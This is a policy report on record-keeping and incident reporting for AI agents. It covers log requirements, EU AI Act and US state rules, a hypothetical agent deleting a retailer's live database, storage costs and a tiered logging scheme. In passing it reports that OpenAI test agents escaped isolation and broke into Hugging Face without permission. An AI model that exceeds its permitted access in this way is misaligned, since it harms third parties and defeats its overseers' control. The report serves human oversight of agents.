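| Continuous recording | An outsider can follow a randomly chosen task from first instruction to last action with no missing entry numbers | Strong: Mountain View, Philadelphia, Hugging Face |
| Version and configuration | Staff can run the recorded version with the recorded settings and inputs | Moderate: Tempe, Cruise |
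| Storage out of reach, with an alarm | The agent's account can't alter an entry, and stopping the recorder raises an alarm within a minute | Moderate: San Antonio, Hugging Face |
| One time base | Entries from different systems share a task identifier, and their clocks agree to a tenth of a second or the log gives the difference | Strong: San Antonio, Philadelphia, Hugging Face |
| Holds and logged deletion | A hold stops deletion of files and keys within an hour, and every deletion leaves an entry | Moderate: Key Largo, Williston |
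| Access log | For any file, the operator can list who opened, copied or exported it | Weak: Cruise |
| Documented format | An outside engineer reconstructs a sample task from the published documentation alone | Moderate: Williston, both Ford crashes |
| Automatic notice | A staged incident reaches a named person at the operator within an hour | Strong: San Antonio, Philadelphia, Hugging Face |

### Duties to record and duties to report

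The law on AI incidents covers reporting much more fully than recording, so a company can meet every reporting deadline and still have no data on what caused an incident.

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents but covers them as AI systems, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* Its logging duties apply only to high-risk agents, and an agent's intended use mostly determines whether it is high-risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services among the high-risk uses. In an example from AAIF, an agent that summarizes internal documents may be subject to few duties under the Act, but it may become high-risk if the company connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants.

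Article 12, which requires automatic event recording, sets minimum log contents for only one category of high-risk system, remote biometric identification. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The article has no comparable list for agents, so it does not specifically require a record of tool calls or permissions. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty but still be useless as evidence that a person could have overseen the decision.

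Article 19, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces, requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control. If the model's developer holds the reasoning text and the deployer holds the tool results, neither has to keep what the other holds. *Right to History* notes that the gap is bigger when an agent runs on someone's own computer, because no provider controls the log.

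Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but lets them send an incomplete first report and finish it later (European Commission, *Article 73*). A provider must also tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in ways that could affect later evaluation of the causes. This is the closest the article comes to a preservation hold, but it doesn't mention the routine deletion of logs. Deployers must inform the provider "immediately", which means within 24 hours under draft guidance, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The Commission had not issued the final guidance when the Future of Privacy Forum described the July 2026 amendments.

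Holistic AI's *Article 113* lists the same postponed start dates for Articles 19 and 26 as for Article 12. The reporting duty starts on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but it probably has little effect yet because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

Even then, the Act may not apply to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. It exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue the exemption covers tests like OpenAI's.

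Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents, which the EU's voluntary code of practice explains in more detail. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says signatories must look for incidents in media reports and databases, report the chain of events and a root cause analysis, and send an update every four weeks. NHTSA, by contrast, has dropped its compulsory update for crashes. Ezell and colleagues, commenting on the code's third draft, complained that the EU had not described what information a root cause analysis should be based on. The code also requires records of safety and risk management to be kept for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but a company could do this and still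 delete an agent's activity log after a month.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes their core requirements as substantially the same. An Illinois report consists of the date, the reason the incident qualifies and "a short, plain description", according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cruise's first crash report to NHTSA was also short and plain, and it omitted the fact that the vehicle had dragged a pedestrian.

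Illinois also requires an annual audit by an independent third party, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first. An auditor could ask to see how a developer keeps its logs, but the retention rule mentioned in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) applies to the audit results.

| Rule | Applies from | Records | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
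| AI Act, Article 12 | December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk systems must be able to log events | None |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Same | Logs under the company's control, for at least six months | Deployer informs provider and authorities immediately |
| AI Act, Article 73 | August 2026, formally | None specified | Within 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for widespread infringements or critical infrastructure |
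| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published July 2025 | Safety and risk-management records, ten years | Within 2 to 15 days; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety framework | Within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety framework | Within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; main duties January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine | Published safety framework, audit results | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk |

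The California and New York entries and Illinois's 2027 date follow The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

### A deleted database

Suppose an engineer at a retailer asks an agent at 9:00 a.m. to clear out a test copy of the company's order database. At 9:20 the agent reads a settings file that wrongly lists the live server's address under the test copy's name. At 2:14 p.m. it issues a command to delete the test copy, which deletes the live database instead. At almost the same moment, the engineer notices something odd and presses "stop". Three weeks earlier, a manager had switched off the prompt that asks a person to confirm deletions.

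| Question | With the field | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who deleted the database? | The agent, using the engineer's account | The account name points to the engineer |
| What was the agent trying to delete? | It requested the test copy; the server deleted the live one | The request alone looks harmless, and the result alone looks reckless |
| Why did the command go to the live server? | The settings file from 9:20 | A log of the last ten minutes begins almost five hours too late |
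| Did a person confirm the deletion? | No; a manager had disabled the prompt | The agent might have ignored a refusal |
| Did "stop" come in time? | It came three seconds after the deletion began | Two clocks that differ by five seconds leave the order open |
| Would the agent do it again? | It repeats the error in a measured share of replays | The retailer has only the vendor's assurance |
| Has anyone removed entries? | The outside recorder and the database server's own log agree | The agent or a member of staff could have deleted some |

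A preservation hold would matter if the retailer discovered the cause late, for instance after first blaming the engineer. A documented format would let the retailer do this analysis itself, and an access log would show whether the manager had opened the records before giving an account. Only automatic notice might reduce the damage, since a hosting company may still be able to restore the data if it hears quickly.

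Even a perfect log would leave some questions open. The agent's reasoning text might suggest that it assumed the server address was correct, but would not prove it. The log also would not settle whether the retailer should have given an agent permission to delete its live database, which is a question about the company's judgment.

Storing all this costs little. An agent that calls its model every 20 seconds for eight hours a day would make 1,440 calls. If each call adds 2,000 tokens of new text at four bytes each, the log would grow by about 11.5 megabytes a day. Adding 512 bytes per call for hashes and signatures, as in *Agent Flight Recorder*, brings that to about 12. A thousand such agents working every day for six months would fill 2.2 terabytes. At an assumed $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing that would cost around $44 a month.

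The estimate depends on what the recorder saves. If it saved the model's full input at each call, say 100,000 tokens, instead of only the new text, the total would rise to about 104 terabytes and $2,100 a month. Saving a half-megabyte screenshot at every step would add about 130 terabytes and $2,600 a month. Even these sums come to a few dollars per agent.

The larger costs are in protecting, redacting and reading the logs. METR's inquiry, for example, used roughly $400,000 worth of model access. But an operator pays for that kind of reading only after a serious incident, so its cost is a weak argument against keeping the logs.

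### Where the comparison with cars fails

The most important difference between autonomous vehicles and AI agents is how much investigators can learn about the software from its logs. Uber's system recorded an explicit classification for each object it detected, but a language model has no labeled field for what it takes a file or an email to be. Investigators can record every input and output, plus the reasoning text, and still know less about the agent's "perception" than the NTSB knew about the Uber car's, and better logging rules won't close that gap.

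A car crash also leaves evidence that no company recorded, such as the stretched taillight filament in San Antonio. When an agent deletes a database, the only evidence is often the records kept by other software, so independent logs from tools are more important for agents than a second recorder is for cars.

Cars come from a limited number of manufacturers, and regulators can order recalls, but anyone can build an agent from a downloaded model and free scaffolding and leave out the logging. Chan and colleagues suggest that compute providers, which supply the hardware agents run on, could help oversee large deployments of such agents. That would still miss agents running on home computers. For those, the practical option is to set rules for the services they contact, such as banks, which can log requests and refuse any from an unidentified agent.

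However, comparing agents with cars overstates how much memory limits logging. Carmakers argued with NHTSA over about a kilobyte of extra data per crash, but most agents run in data centers, where such limits don't apply.

### Matching the log to the risk

Applying all eleven requirements to an agent that summarizes one person's notes would be a waste of money and an invasion of privacy. A tiered rule could set the minimum by what an agent is able to do:

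| Tier | Agents covered | Minimum log | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Can only read and draft for one user | Requests, results, errors and model version; may stay on the user's machine | 30 days |
| Standard | Can change data, send messages or spend money | All eleven requirements | Six months |
| High | Can seriously harm many people or disrupt essential services | All eleven, a second record held by another party, and an agent that stops when recording stops | Two years |

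These retention periods are judgments with some basis in practice. The shortest and longest match Anthropic's in 2025. Six months is the AI Act's minimum, and it would have covered the three months between the agents' first file on OpenAI's shared service and the discovery that they had broken into Hugging Face.

This scheme would classify some agents differently from the AI Act, which looks mainly at intended use. The retailer's agent was supposed to tidy a test database, which is not among the Act's high-risk uses, so Article 12 would probably not apply to it. This scheme puts the agent in the standard tier because it could delete live data.

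Permissions are an imperfect guide too, because OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face without permission, even though they were meant to be isolated. The tier for a test should therefore depend on what the agent could do if its isolation failed, and a test of hacking ability with the safeguards off belongs in the high tier. For everyday agents, the scheme gives operators a reason to grant fewer permissions. If the retailer had let its agent propose deletions but not carry them out, it could have kept a simpler log, and the mislabeled file would not have led the agent to delete the live database.
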